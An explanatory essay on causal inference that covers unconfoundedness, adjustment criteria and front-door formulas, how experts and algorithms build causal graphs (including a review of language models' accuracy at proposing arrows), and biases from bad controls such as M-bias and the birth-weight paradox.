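Potential outcomes follow from the equations behind a causal graph. Y(x) is the value that the equation for Y produces when we replace X with x. Severe patients in the hospital die if their disturbance u_Y is below 0.50 without the drug, or below 0.40 with it. A severe patient whose u_Y is 0.45 would therefore die without the drug and survive with it.

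The key assumption is *unconfoundedness*: given Z, the treatment X is independent of Y(1) and of Y(0). The statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin set it out in 1983 under the name ignorability, and epidemiologists call it exchangeability. In the hospital, it means that the 400 severe patients who got the drug would have died at the same rate without it as the 100 severe patients who did not get it. The formula then takes three lines:

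P(Y(x) = y) = Σ_z P(Y(x) = y | z) · P(z)

= Σ_z P(Y(x) = y | x, z) · P(z)

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

The second line uses unconfoundedness, which lets us look only at patients who received x. The third line uses *consistency*, the assumption that a patient who received x has the outcome Y(x). Baishya and Srinivasan (2025), in *An Introduction to Causal Modelling*, list two conditions behind consistency. The treatment must not come in several versions with different effects, and one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Vaccines break the second condition because they also protect the people around those who receive them.

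An experimenter can make unconfoundedness true by design. Baishya and Srinivasan describe a hypothetical trial that gives heart transplants to critically ill patients with probability 0.75 and to stable patients with probability 0.5. Of the 13 patients who get a transplant, 7 die, compared with 3 of the 7 who don't get one. But two-thirds of the critically ill patients and a quarter of the stable patients die, with or without a transplant. From these numbers, 12 of the 20 patients must be critically ill, so the adjustment formula gives a death risk of 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 50% both with and without a transplant, which means the transplant has no effect on the risk of death.

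Potential outcomes are also convenient for studying part of a population. The treated patients in our hospital died at a rate of 33%. Under unconfoundedness, we can estimate their death rate without the drug by applying the untreated death rates to their own mix of severity, which gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%. The drug therefore saved 45 of these 500 patients. The untreated group died at a rate of 18%, and would have died at a rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% with the drug, so treating them would have saved another 30. Together these are the 75 lives from before. The drug does more for the group that got it because doctors gave it mostly to severe patients, whom it helps more.

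### Why the graph and the potential outcomes agree

The hospital example illustrates the link between the two approaches. Among patients of the same severity, who gets the drug depends only on the disturbance u_X, and each potential outcome depends only on u_Y. The two disturbances are independent, so unconfoundedness holds. If both disturbances included frailty, unconfoundedness would fail, and the graph would have an open backdoor path through frailty.

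For other graphs, it helps to split the treatment into two variables. Bartels (2026), in *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions*, does this by building on work by Thomas Richardson and James Robins. One variable is the treatment that a patient would get in the ordinary course of things, and the other is the treatment that somebody imposes. In ordinary records the two are always equal. Under an intervention they are independent, so a patient whose doctor would have withheld the drug may get it anyway. Arrows that used to enter the treatment now enter the doctor's choice, and arrows that used to leave the treatment now leave the imposed drug:

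```
doctor's choice <--- severity ---> death <--- imposed drug
```

The doctors' choice has no effects in this graph. Its only open path to death is the original backdoor path, which conditioning on severity closes. So if everyone got the drug, the doctors' choices would not help predict who dies among patients of the same severity. This condition is called unconfoundedness, and here it follows from the graph by d-separation.

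Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins prove in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012, originally 2010) that the adjustment formula is correct in every model with a given graph if and only if unconfoundedness holds in every model with that graph. The result has to cover every model because in a single model the formula can be right by coincidence. They conclude that researchers who want to adjust but are unwilling to commit to a graph might as well assume unconfoundedness, since any other assumption that justifies adjustment implies it.

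Researchers disagree about which version of the assumption is easier to judge. Unconfoundedness concerns outcomes that nobody has seen, for example that doctors' choices among equally severe patients are unrelated to how those patients would have fared under each treatment. Pearl argues that a graph replaces such judgements with a systematic procedure. A doctor can more easily answer questions like "What else do you look at before you prescribe?" and "Does that affect survival?" However, Shpitser and colleagues acknowledge that working out the exact causal relationships a graph needs is very difficult in practice, and that discussing which variables came before treatment is much easier.

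I think Pearl's case is stronger for detecting mistakes, since a colleague can point to a missing arrow. But the choice of language does not make the assumption weaker. Cox and Wermuth thought epidemiologists were wise to be cautious about causal claims because they doubted that every common cause had been dealt with. I discuss whether data can settle that doubt in a later section.

### Sets that work although they fail the criterion

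The backdoor criterion is sufficient for the formula to be correct, but it is not necessary. Shpitser and colleagues illustrate this with a study of a drug, an outcome that researchers measure soon afterwards, and long-term alcohol abuse. The researchers do not know whether the drinking began before or after the drug. If it came first, it damaged the liver, which affected both the patient's reaction to the drug and the outcome. It is then a confounder, and adjusting for it is necessary. If it came later, the drug may have influenced the drinking, but the drinking had no time to affect the outcome:

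alcohol abuse ← drug → outcome

In this second graph, alcohol abuse is a descendant of the treatment, so it fails the no-descendants condition, but adjusting for it does no harm. Among patients with the same treatment, drinking is unrelated to the outcome, so P(y | x, z) is the same for every z. The weights P(z) are wrong, but any weights that add up to 1 give the same average. The researchers can therefore adjust for alcohol abuse without knowing which graph is right.

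Shpitser and colleagues went on to find the exact boundary. Call a path *causal* if all its arrows point from X towards Y, and *non-causal* otherwise. For a single treatment, their *adjustment criterion* has two parts:

- Z contains no variable that lies on a causal path from X to Y (apart from X, which is never in Z), and no descendant of such a variable;
- Z blocks every non-causal path from X to Y.

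The adjustment formula is correct in every model with the graph if and only if Z meets this criterion. Shpitser later revised the criterion in an unpublished addendum, and Perković and colleagues gave proofs for the revised version.

The backdoor criterion bans adjusting for variables along causal paths because holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect. Adjusting for descendants of those variables does the same to a lesser degree. Suppose a hospital randomizes the dose of a drug, which shortens the stay with a standardized coefficient of −0.2, and the length of stay affects the bill with a coefficient of 0.8. Because randomization prevents confounding, the simple slope of stay on dose is correct. If we adjust for the bill, the slope shrinks to −0.07, and almost two-thirds of the drug's estimated benefit disappears. This happens because the adjustment compares patients with similar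 bills, and patients who stayed for different lengths of time have similar bills only if something else offset the difference.

The backdoor criterion also excludes descendants of X from the adjustment set. This keeps non-causal paths that start with an arrow out of X, such as X → C ← U → Y, blocked, so we don't have to check them. Each of these paths contains a collider that is a descendant of X, and it stays closed as long as we don't adjust for it or any of its descendants. If we allow some descendants of X into the set, we have to check these paths too.

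The wider criterion rarely changes what a researcher can learn. Shpitser and colleagues prove that dropping every descendant of the treatment from a valid adjustment set leaves a set that satisfies the backdoor criterion. So for a single treatment, some set satisfies the backdoor criterion whenever a valid adjustment set exists.

### Effects that no single adjustment can give

Some effects are computable from the data even though no set of variables makes the adjustment formula correct. One common case involves treatments at several times. Maathuis and Colombo give a graph that fits a hospital where Monday's dose affects Tuesday's symptoms, and the doctors use those symptoms to choose Tuesday's dose. The symptoms also affect the outcome:

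```
Monday's dose ---> symptoms ---> Tuesday's dose
                       |                |
                       v                |
                    outcome <-----------+
```

We want the effect of setting both doses. Symptoms are a confounder for Tuesday's dose, so we have to adjust for them, but they are also on the causal path from Monday's dose, so we must not. The solution is to change the weights. With x₁ and x₂ for the two doses and z for symptoms,

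P(y | do(x₁, x₂)) = Σ_z P(y | x₂, z) · P(z | x₁)

Each group of patients with the same symptoms now counts in proportion to how common those symptoms are after Monday's dose x₁, instead of how common they are overall.

Another case is an unmeasured confounder combined with a measured mediator. Pearl's example is smoking, the tar it deposits in the lungs, and cancer, with a hypothetical gene that causes both a craving for nicotine and cancer. Nobody has measured the gene, so no set blocks smoking ← gene → cancer. But two smaller effects are within reach. The effect of smoking on tar needs no adjustment, because the only backdoor path between them is closed at cancer, a collider. The effect of tar on cancer has the backdoor path tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, and adjusting for smoking closes it. Combining the two gives the *front-door formula*:

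P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′)

Here x is smoking, z is tar, and x′ runs over all the values of smoking. The inner sum is the adjustment formula for the effect of tar. The method relies on the strong assumptions that smoking affects cancer only through tar and that the gene affects tar only through smoking.

### Graphs known only in part

Researchers sometimes know only part of the graph. They may not know which way some arrows point, because several graphs imply the same independences, or they may suspect hidden variables, or both. Maathuis and Colombo extended the backdoor criterion to these situations, and Perković and colleagues did the same for the adjustment criterion and added it to the software packages dagitty and pcalg. A set is valid only if it works in every graph that remains possible. If hidden variables are possible, for example, a graph with only X →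 Y has no valid set, because X and Y might also have an unmeasured common cause. A third variable can sometimes rule that out. Suppose V affects X, and V is independent of Y among cases with the same X. If X and Y had a hidden common cause, X would be a collider between V and that cause, so conditioning on X would make V and Y associated. Their independence is therefore evidence against a hidden common cause, assuming faithfulness.

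## Drawing the graph

Researchers need to draw a causal graph before they can apply the backdoor criterion, but there is little written advice on how to do it. Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024), in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, searched three databases and found guidance on building a graph in only eight of 902 records. They found three more guides in reference lists. All eleven guides begin by defining the treatment and the outcome, then adding their common causes, including unmeasured ones. They differ over how to handle the arrows, and none explains how to consult the experts whose knowledge the arrows should record.

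### Fixing the question

A graph about "drinking" and "death" is too vague to debate. In their worked example, Feeney and colleagues define the treatment as a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, the outcome as death within five years, and the population as people of drinking age in the UK. They choose to study the effect of the disorder on the people who have it, compared with the same people had they not had it.

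In the hospital example, the treatment could be the drug given on the day of admission, and the outcome could be death within a month. The population is everyone admitted with the disease. The choice of effect matters too, because the drug cuts the death rate by 7.5 percentage points across all patients but by 9 points among those who got it.

A variable's role in the graph depends on when it occurs. Poppe and colleagues use the example of whether a week of regular exercise improves older people's memory on the following day. Sleep quality before that week may be a common cause of exercise and memory, but sleep on the last night of the week may be a mediator. A graph with a single "sleep" node can't represent the two separately.

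It is best to draw the graph before collecting data, while researchers can still plan to measure the variables it shows are needed for adjustment. Feeney and colleagues also advise publishing the graph in advance, so that nobody can change the arrows after seeing the results.

### Adding common causes

The next step is to add every common cause of the treatment and the outcome, then every common cause of any two variables already in the graph, repeating until there are no more to add. A variable that affects only one of the others can be left out, such as a one-week shortage at the pharmacy that affected only who got the drug.

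Suppose the 1,000 patients came from two hospitals, one better than the other. Severity is already in the graph. We add age, because doctors take it into account when prescribing and older patients die more often. We also add hospital quality, because the better hospital prescribes the drug more often and has better nursing. The doctors then tell us that they watch patients stand up before prescribing, and tend to withhold the drug from anyone who sways. We add unsteadiness, even though it isn't in any record, and frailty, because it makes patients both unsteady and more likely to die.

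Poppe and colleagues find no clear-cut rule for when to stop adding variables to the graph. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, take the strictest position, that a graph of a real process should include all the variables involved, even those nobody has thought of yet. In practice, this means drawing a node for unknown common causes.

The final alcohol graph in Feeney and colleagues' paper includes such a U, which might be family support. Without U, the graph has two small valid adjustment sets. Both contain access to care and heavy drinking, and the third variable is either socioeconomic position or family history of alcohol use. Adding U leaves no valid set, so anyone who always draws U will always find that adjustment fails. Feeney and colleagues get around this by choosing the adjustment set as if U did not exist and then calculating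 how much a real U could change the result. Ellison and Rhoma accept that concentrating on the variables that matter most may be enough for a single effect. But deciding that the others matter little is also a judgement, and it can't be made from the graph.

### Starting with every arrow

Six of the eleven guides tell researchers to add arrows one at a time, wherever there is reason to expect an effect. Two recommend drawing every possible arrow and then removing those that somebody can argue against. The second approach fits the graph's logic better, since leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, also recommend assuming an arrow between any two variables and giving reasons for each omission.

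Time order gives the arrows their directions. The enlarged hospital graph has seven variables and therefore 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 possible arrows, each from an earlier variable to a later one. Suppose that the researchers can justify removing four:

| Variable, in time order | Arrows kept, from | Arrows removed, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Age | (first in order) | |
| Frailty | age | |
| Severity | age, frailty | |
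| Hospital quality | severity | age, frailty: ambulance crews choose the hospital by a written rule that mentions only severity |
| Unsteadiness | age, frailty, severity | hospital quality: the doctor looks before any care begins |
| Drug | age, severity, hospital quality, unsteadiness | frailty: doctors learn of it only by watching patients stand |
| Death | all six of the others | |

The researchers wanted to remove the arrow from unsteadiness to death as well, until a nurse reminded them that unsteady patients fall.

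The direct causes of a treatment are always a valid adjustment set. For the drug, these are age, severity, hospital quality and unsteadiness, so frailty does not have to be included. But the records don't include unsteadiness, so the path drug ← unsteadiness ← frailty → death stays open whichever recorded variables we adjust for. A new study could fix this by having doctors record whether each patient is unsteady.

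The table also shows that the omitted arrow from frailty to the drug most needs checking. The researchers could restore the arrows into hospital quality and unsteadiness without changing the adjustment set, because the drug's direct causes would stay the same. But if doctors also read about a patient's frailty in a letter from the family physician, the arrow from frailty to the drug has to go back in, and a box for unsteadiness is no longer enough.

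Starting with every possible arrow is laborious, because a graph with 12 variables has 66 of them and one with 28 has 378. Large graphs are also hard to read. When Tennant and colleagues counted the variables and arrows in 144 published graphs, their first count was wrong for 39% of the graphs. They made fewer mistakes when the arrows all ran from left to right or from top to bottom.

Time order doesn't always show which way an arrow should point, as when a survey measures two variables on the same day. One guide says to draw the arrow in the direction of the stronger effect. It seems safer to draw one graph for each direction and see whether the estimate changes, as two other guides suggest.

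Neither approach protects against leaving out a variable. Someone who starts with every arrow has to justify each one they remove, but not the absence of a variable they never considered.

### Marking how cases entered the data

A graph should also include a node for selection, meaning whether a case is in the data. Researchers draw a box around this node to show that they have conditioned on it, since they see only the selected cases. Three of the eleven guides mention this step.

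In the memory example, Poppe and colleagues suppose that people who already exercise are more likely to volunteer for the study, and so are people who worry about their memory. Volunteering is then a collider, and the study conditions on it:

exercise this week ← exercise last month → volunteering ← memory complaints → memory

Adjusting for either last month's exercise or the memory complaints closes this path. The result may still not hold for people who did not volunteer.

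Adjustment can't correct for some other kinds of selection. Feeney and colleagues consider a study of heavy drinking and death that includes only people aged 65 and over. Heavy drinkers are less likely to join a study, and those who died young can't join. In the graph, arrows run directly from both treatment and outcome to selection, so there is no variable in between to adjust for. A researcher who draws this graph before recruiting participants can include younger people.

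In Poppe and colleagues' procedure, the researcher also accounts for measurement error by adding one node for a variable and another for its recorded value. Feeney and colleagues say few people do this, because it greatly complicates the graph.

### Where knowledge of the arrows comes from

Researchers usually start from published studies. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* (Ferguson, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives a protocol for reading them, using the effect of parents' past drinking on their adolescent children's drinking as an example. For each study, the reviewer draws the treatment, the outcome and every variable the study controlled for. The reviewer at first treats each control variable as a common cause of the treatment and outcome, and draws lines between all the variables.

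The reviewer then tests each arrow in both directions, asking whether the cause could have come before the effect, whether the effect is plausible, and whether any theory supports it. A lack of theory isn't a reason to delete an arrow. The last test is a thought experiment. To judge the arrow from sex to adolescent drinking, for example, the reviewer imagines that every adolescent in the study was male, then that every one was female, and asks whether average drinking would differ. The reviewer publishes the answers in a decision log. Finally, the reviewer combines the remaining arrows from all the studies into one graph.

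One hypothetical example study controls for adolescents' sex and their use of other drugs, but neither is a confounder. The adolescents' sex did not influence their parents' earlier drinking. Their drug use came after that drinking, so it may be a mediator, in which case controlling for it removes part of the effect of the drinking.

The protocol catches mistakes like these, but it starts with the variables that earlier researchers controlled for. If none of them thought of a confounder or had data on it, the reviewer has to think of it unaided. Poppe and colleagues add that the protocol becomes infeasible when the literature is large. It is also easy to weaken. *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research* (2025) applies it by taking statistically significant links from each study as the candidate arrows, but a link can be significant because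 of confounding. An effect that small studies failed to detect never becomes a candidate, so its arrow is left out without any argument for the strong assumption that the effect is zero.

People who know the setting can identify confounders that are missing from a graph based on the literature. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop about written online consultations with doctors in England. The 20 participants included patients, a nurse, a pharmacist, general practitioners and health service managers. One group drew a graph for the effect of these consultations on the use of hospital services, and the researchers separately drew their own from the literature. The graphs shared seven confounders, including age, income and the patient's state of health. The researchers' graph had six others, such as the number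 of patients per provider, and the participants' graph had two others, the patient's command of English and skill with digital technology.

We can roughly estimate how many confounders both lists missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Here the catches are the two lists, which have 13 and 9 confounders with 7 in common. This suggests a total of 13 × 9 / 7, or about 17. The lists together contain 15, so both missed about two. But the method assumes that the catches are independent, and a confounder that is obvious to one group is probably obvious to the other, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The participants also had little time. The plan was to start from a graph with every arrow, but the participants spent the discussion naming confounders instead, and the researchers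 had to fill in missing arrows afterwards. The researchers left a U in the group's graph because there had been no time to rule out other confounders.

Experts are most reliable about events they can observe directly. In *Urinary tract infections in children* (2022), many arrows in the graph caused no controversy because clinicians could often see one event follow another. Experts disagree where the process is hidden. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of Alzheimer's disease for which five specialists each drew a version. The versions differed substantially, and the final graph kept the arrows that at least two specialists had drawn. This rule is less cautious than it looks, because it removes any arrow that only one specialist believed in, and leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim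 than including it. It seems better to follow Feeney and colleagues' advice to keep several graphs when experts can't agree and analyse the data under each.

Experts asked to list everything that matters can also forget things they do by habit. A later section describes how having doctors compare pairs of patients can bring out signs like the unsteadiness.

Experiments provide the best evidence for an arrow. If researchers change one variable at random and another one responds, the first affects the second. For example, they could give doctors written case descriptions in which the patient's age varies at random, and see whether the prescriptions change. But such an experiment shows only that a causal route exists, and the route may pass through other variables in the graph. A finding of no average effect doesn't rule out an arrow, because an effect that helps some people and harms others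 can average out to zero. Some variables, such as frailty, can't be assigned at random, and Ellison and Rhoma also note that experiments are expensive and often unethical.

### Why algorithms cannot finish the job

A causal graph implies independences between variables, so in *causal discovery*, researchers try to infer the graph from the independences in the data. The PC algorithm, a classic method, starts with a line between every two variables. It removes a line if it finds that the two variables are independent given some set of the others, then works out the direction of as many of the remaining lines as it can.

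Researchers can infer the direction of some arrows from the data, because a collider, such as severity in the earlier example of delay and age, implies different independences from a chain or a fork.

Often, though, the data leave the direction of an arrow open. The simplest case has two variables. If we leave severity out of the hospital table, half the patients get the drug, and 33% of the treated and 18% of the untreated die. The graph X → Y reproduces this if a coin flip assigns the drug and patients then die at those two rates. The graph Y → X reproduces it if 25.5% of patients die and the drug then goes to 64.7% of those who die and 45% of those who survive. Both versions produce 165 treated deaths and 90 untreated deaths among 1,000 patients. In general, P(x) · P(y | x) equals P(y) · P(x | y), so no amount of data on X and Y can favour either graph. Here we know that the prescription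 came before the death, but we wouldn't know which came first if we measured depression and unemployment in a single survey.

Two graphs of any size imply the same independences whenever they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Severity, drug and death are all linked to one another, so all six ways of ordering them fit the hospital's table equally well, and an algorithm that has only the table cannot choose between them. Treating everyone instead of no one would save 75 lives if severity came before the drug, but would cause 150 more deaths if the drug came before severity.

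Algorithms also need assumptions. The PC algorithm needs faithfulness, and it needs the data to contain every common cause of any two variables in the graph. Poppe and colleagues call the second assumption strong, and a researcher worried about confounding doesn't know whether it holds. Other algorithms allow for hidden common causes but leave more of the graph undecided. Still others determine the directions of the arrows by assuming, for instance, that the equations are linear and the disturbances are not normally distributed.

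Srivastava and colleagues tried seven such methods on four recent graphs that rest on expert judgement. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed arrows that were right with the share of true arrows that the method found. The best statistical method scored between 0.28 and 0.59 on the three graphs with 11 variables each, and 0.04 on the fourth, which has 63.

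Language models can propose arrows from what they have read, and studies from 2025 and 2026 reach mixed conclusions about the quality of these proposals. Srivastava and colleagues found that models of the GPT-4 generation could reproduce several famous textbook graphs almost perfectly, apparently from memory. On the four recent graphs, the best model-only method scored between 0.05 and 0.60. Combining the model's arrows with the PC algorithm raised the scores on the three smaller graphs to between 0.67 and 0.73. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, found that access to more than 2,500 papers raised a model's score from 0.55 to 0.83 on a graph of the energy that walking takes. On a second graph, about gait, the same model did better without the papers (0.71 against at most 0.63). The PC algorithm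 scored 0.18 and 0.24 on these two graphs. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, are the most sceptical. They argue that language models should only speed up an algorithm's search and never decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. They also show that prompts containing parts of the right answer can inflate a model's score. In *CausalGuard* (2026), a model proposes whole graphs, independence tests eliminate some, and the data determine how much weight the others get. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. But Srivastava's and Batool's teams gave the models the list of variables in their graph-drawing tests, so a high score is little evidence that a model would have thought of the unsteady patients.

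### Graphs in published studies

Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 whose authors reported using causal graphs. Only 144 of the articles (62%) made a graph available. The typical graph had 12 variables and just under half of the possible arrows, and only four graphs had every possible arrow. Only eight of the 144 articles included references to support any of the arrows. Nobody reported testing a graph against the data, although a graph with missing arrows usually implies independences that a researcher can check.

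Of the 144 graphs, 53 (37%) showed at least one unobserved variable. Taken literally, the other 91 would mean that the researchers had data on every common cause. Few of them probably believed this. More likely, they drew only the variables they had data on, when they should have drawn the graph first and then checked which variables they had measured.

These articles are now fairly old, and the sample leans towards users of one software package, DAGitty. In *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) looked at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*, where one would expect the highest standards, and found 72 usable graphs in 66 studies.

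| Of the 72 graphs | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers said they drew it at the design stage | 26 | 36% |
| Researchers reported consulting experts | 11 | 15% |
| Researchers cited published evidence for the arrows | 11 | 15% |
| Researchers gave no support for the arrows | 50 | 70% |
| Adjustment differed from the one the graph implied | 39 | 54% |

For the remaining 11 graphs, the researchers mentioned evidence for the arrows but did not cite it. Some teams may have done more than they reported. If Tennant and colleagues are right that the arrows a researcher leaves out need more defending than the ones included, the 70% also counts the wrong thing. Deng and Du did not count how many teams defended their omissions.

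The mismatches in adjustment are harder to excuse. In 23 cases, the researchers adjusted for variables that, according to the graph, did not need adjustment, and 7 of these involved variables that weren't in the graph. In 19 of the 67 graphs that showed confounders, the researchers did not adjust for every confounder. In 15 of those 19, they had no data on a confounder they had drawn but published an estimate anyway. Deng and Du did not examine how far the mismatches changed the estimates. Ellison and Rhoma worry that readers will take a graph as a sign of rigour in itself, and that drawing one could turn into "virtue signaling".

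## Choosing what to adjust for and what to leave alone

Even with a correct graph, a researcher may have several valid sets of variables to adjust for, and some give more precise estimates than others. Other variables are best left alone, because adjusting for them creates a bias or makes an existing one worse.

### Finding the valid sets

In the earlier graph with wealth and genes, which has the shape of one in Pearl's 1995 paper, four backdoor paths run from the drug to death. The table shows which of them are open under each choice of variables:

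| Backdoor path | No adjustment | Severity | Severity, insurance | Severity, heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drug ← severity → death | open | closed | closed | closed |
| drug ← severity ← genes → heart disease → death | open | closed | closed | closed |
| drug ← insurance ← wealth → severity → death | open | closed | closed | closed |
| drug ← insurance ← wealth → severity ← genes → heart disease → death | closed | open | closed | closed |

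Every valid set must include severity because it is the only variable between drug and death on the shortest backdoor path. Adjusting for severity opens the longest path, but also adjusting for at least one of the other four variables closes it. That makes 15 valid sets, including those with wealth or genes, which the hospital has no data on.

Checking every possible adjustment set by hand soon becomes impossible, since a graph with 28 variables has 26 candidates for adjustment, which form about 67 million sets. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor, 2019) describes the algorithms that the free program DAGitty uses to avoid checking them all. The program first deletes the first arrow of each causal path from the treatment to the outcome. It then rules out the variables on those paths and their descendants, and looks for sets that d-separate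 the treatment from the outcome in the remaining graph. In the moral graph, this means finding nodes whose removal cuts every route between the two. Fast methods for this kind of problem already existed because it also arises in pipe and road networks.

A valid set is *minimal* if it stops being valid when any one variable is removed. It is *minimum* if no valid set has fewer variables. Van der Zander and colleagues illustrate the difference with a textbook graph for the effect of low education on diabetes. Family income in childhood affects a person's education and the mother's risk of diabetes. The mother's genes affect her own diabetes and her child's, and her diabetes also affects the child's directly:

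```
 family income          mother's genes
    |        \            /        |
    v         v          v         |
   low       mother's diabetes     |
 education          |              |
    |               v              v
    +---------> child's diabetes <-+
```

Income alone is the smallest valid adjustment set. Mother's diabetes and mother's genes together form another minimal set, because neither is enough alone. The smallest set is not always the best one to use, since people with high incomes may be unwilling to report them on a questionnaire, whereas genetic risk is expensive to measure but reliable. DAGitty's algorithms can accept a weight for each variable and look for the valid set with the lowest total weight. They can also exclude variables that nobody measured.

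### Which valid set is most precise

All valid sets give the same answer in an infinitely large sample. In a real sample they differ in precision, and for a linear regression a short formula explains why. The variance of the estimated effect is approximately

(variance of Y left over after X and Z) / (n × variance of X left over after Z)

where n is the number of cases. A variable that explains the outcome makes the numerator smaller, which helps. A variable that explains only the treatment makes the denominator smaller, which hurts.

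Suppose that nothing confounds the dose of a drug and the length of stay, and that the dose shortens the stay with a standardized coefficient of −0.2. If age affects the stay with a coefficient of 0.6 and has no effect on the dose, adjusting for age cuts the leftover variance of the stay from 0.96 to 0.60, which improves precision as much as having 60% more patients. Suppose instead that some doctors tend to give higher doses, and that the doctor on duty affects the dose with a coefficient of 0.6 but has no other effect on the stay. Adjusting for the doctor cuts the leftover variance of the dose from 1 to 0.64, so the study would need 56% more patients to regain the precision it had without the adjustment.

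Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, therefore advise choosing variables close to the outcome over variables close to the treatment, as long as the set remains valid. In the graph with wealth and genes, severity and heart disease are the better pair to adjust for. Adding insurance would remove no further bias and would reduce precision somewhat. A larger set can also give a more precise estimate than a minimal one. Van der Zander and colleagues note that mother's diabetes probably predicts the child's diabetes well, so adjusting for it along with family income may be more precise than adjusting for income alone.

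### Variables that the treatment affects

Suppose the drug works entirely by lowering fever. The coefficient of dose on the next day's fever is −0.5, and the coefficient of that fever on a score of how badly the patient fares is 0.5, so the dose's total effect on the score is −0.25. A researcher who adjusts for the next day's fever compares patients with the same fever that day and finds no effect, an error called *overcontrol bias*.

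Some researchers adjust for a mediator on purpose, to estimate the direct effect that does not pass through it, but this can also give a wrong answer. Suppose the example also includes an unmeasured infection that raises both the fever and the score, each with a coefficient of 0.5. The infection does not affect the dose, so the simple comparison is still correct. But fever is a collider between dose and infection. Among patients with the same fever, those on a high dose tend to have worse infections, and the adjusted estimate is +0.17. This makes the drug look harmful, even though its direct effect is zero and its total effect is beneficial.

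It isn't always clear whether a variable is a mediator. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, describe studies of physical activity that record obesity once, at the start. Obesity may have made people less active, or inactivity may have made them obese, and a single measurement reflects years of both effects. Some researchers advise publishing the estimate with and without adjusting for obesity, but if obesity is both a confounder and a mediator, neither estimate is the total effect of physical activity.

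The *birth-weight paradox* is the best-known case of harm from adjusting for an effect of the treatment. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. An invented example shows how this can happen even if smoking protects no baby. Suppose there are 1,000 babies of smokers and 1,000 of non-smokers. In each group, 100 babies have a birth defect, and all of those have a low birth weight. Of the other 900 in each group, 300 smokers' babies and 100 non-smokers' babies have a low birth weight. Among non-smokers' babies, 20% of those with a defect and 1% of the others die. Smoking raises these rates to 21% and 2%. Among babies with a low birth weight, 27 of the 400 born to smokers die (6.75%), compared with 21 of the 200 born to non-smokers (10.5%), because birth defects are less common among the smokers' low-weight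 babies.

| | Smokers' babies | Of whom died | Non-smokers' babies | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low birth weight | 400 | 27 (6.8%) | 200 | 21 (10.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 39 (3.9%) | 1,000 | 29 (2.9%) |

Half of the non-smokers' small babies are small because of a birth defect, compared with a quarter of the smokers'. Smoking is a less dangerous cause of small size than a birth defect. Cinelli and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation of the real finding and suggest malnutrition as another possible hidden cause.

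Adjusting for an effect of the outcome, such as the hospital bill in an earlier example, also causes bias, and so does selecting cases by such an effect. Records from nineteenth-century Britain and the United States suggest that men became shorter while nutrition improved. Cinelli and colleagues, drawing on the economic historian Eric Schneider, point out that many of the measurements come from soldiers and prisoners. Tall men may have had better jobs to choose from, leaving shorter men to join the army, so a sample of soldiers would be selected by height, the outcome. Poor nutrition and short stature may each have made prison more likely too, which would make imprisonment a collider between treatment and outcome.

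If the treatment has no effect and there is no confounding, treatment and outcome remain independent even after adjusting for a variable affected only by the outcome. Researchers can therefore still test whether the effect is zero after this adjustment, although the estimate of its size is wrong.

Adjusting for a variable that the treatment affects is sometimes harmless and occasionally useful. Suppose a drug causes a rash, and patients are more likely to come back for a check-up if they have a rash or are in good general health. If the researcher has data only on those who came back, the path drug → rash → check-up ← health → outcome is open. Adjusting for the rash closes it, although the rash is a descendant of the drug.

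### Harmful variables from before the treatment

A variable that comes before the treatment can't be a mediator, but it can be a collider. Shrier and Platt (2008), in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, discuss whether warming up protects athletes from injury. In their graph, motivated teams warm up more, and their aggressive play also affects how many past injuries the players have. Contact sports cause more past injuries, and they also cause bruises that worsen players' balance and so lead to new injuries:

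warming up ← motivation → previous injury ← contact sport → bruises → balance → new injury

This path is closed unless a researcher adjusts for previous injury. The resulting error is called *M-bias*, because the path looks like the letter M when the two hidden causes are drawn at the top. In the graph, neuromuscular fatigue and tissue weakness form a valid adjustment set, but adding previous injury makes it invalid. A researcher without a graph would probably include previous injury, because it is associated with warming up and predicts new injuries.

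In a standardized linear model where the four arrows of the M have coefficients a, b, c and d, with a and b on the treatment's side, adjusting for the collider creates a bias of

−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

An ordinary fork with coefficients a and b leaves a bias of ab when nobody adjusts for the common cause. If every coefficient has the same size, the two compare as follows:

| Size of every coefficient | Bias from ignoring a fork | Bias from adjusting for the middle of an M |
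|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.32 |

M-bias is a product of four coefficients, so it is tiny when the causes are weak and substantial when they are strong.

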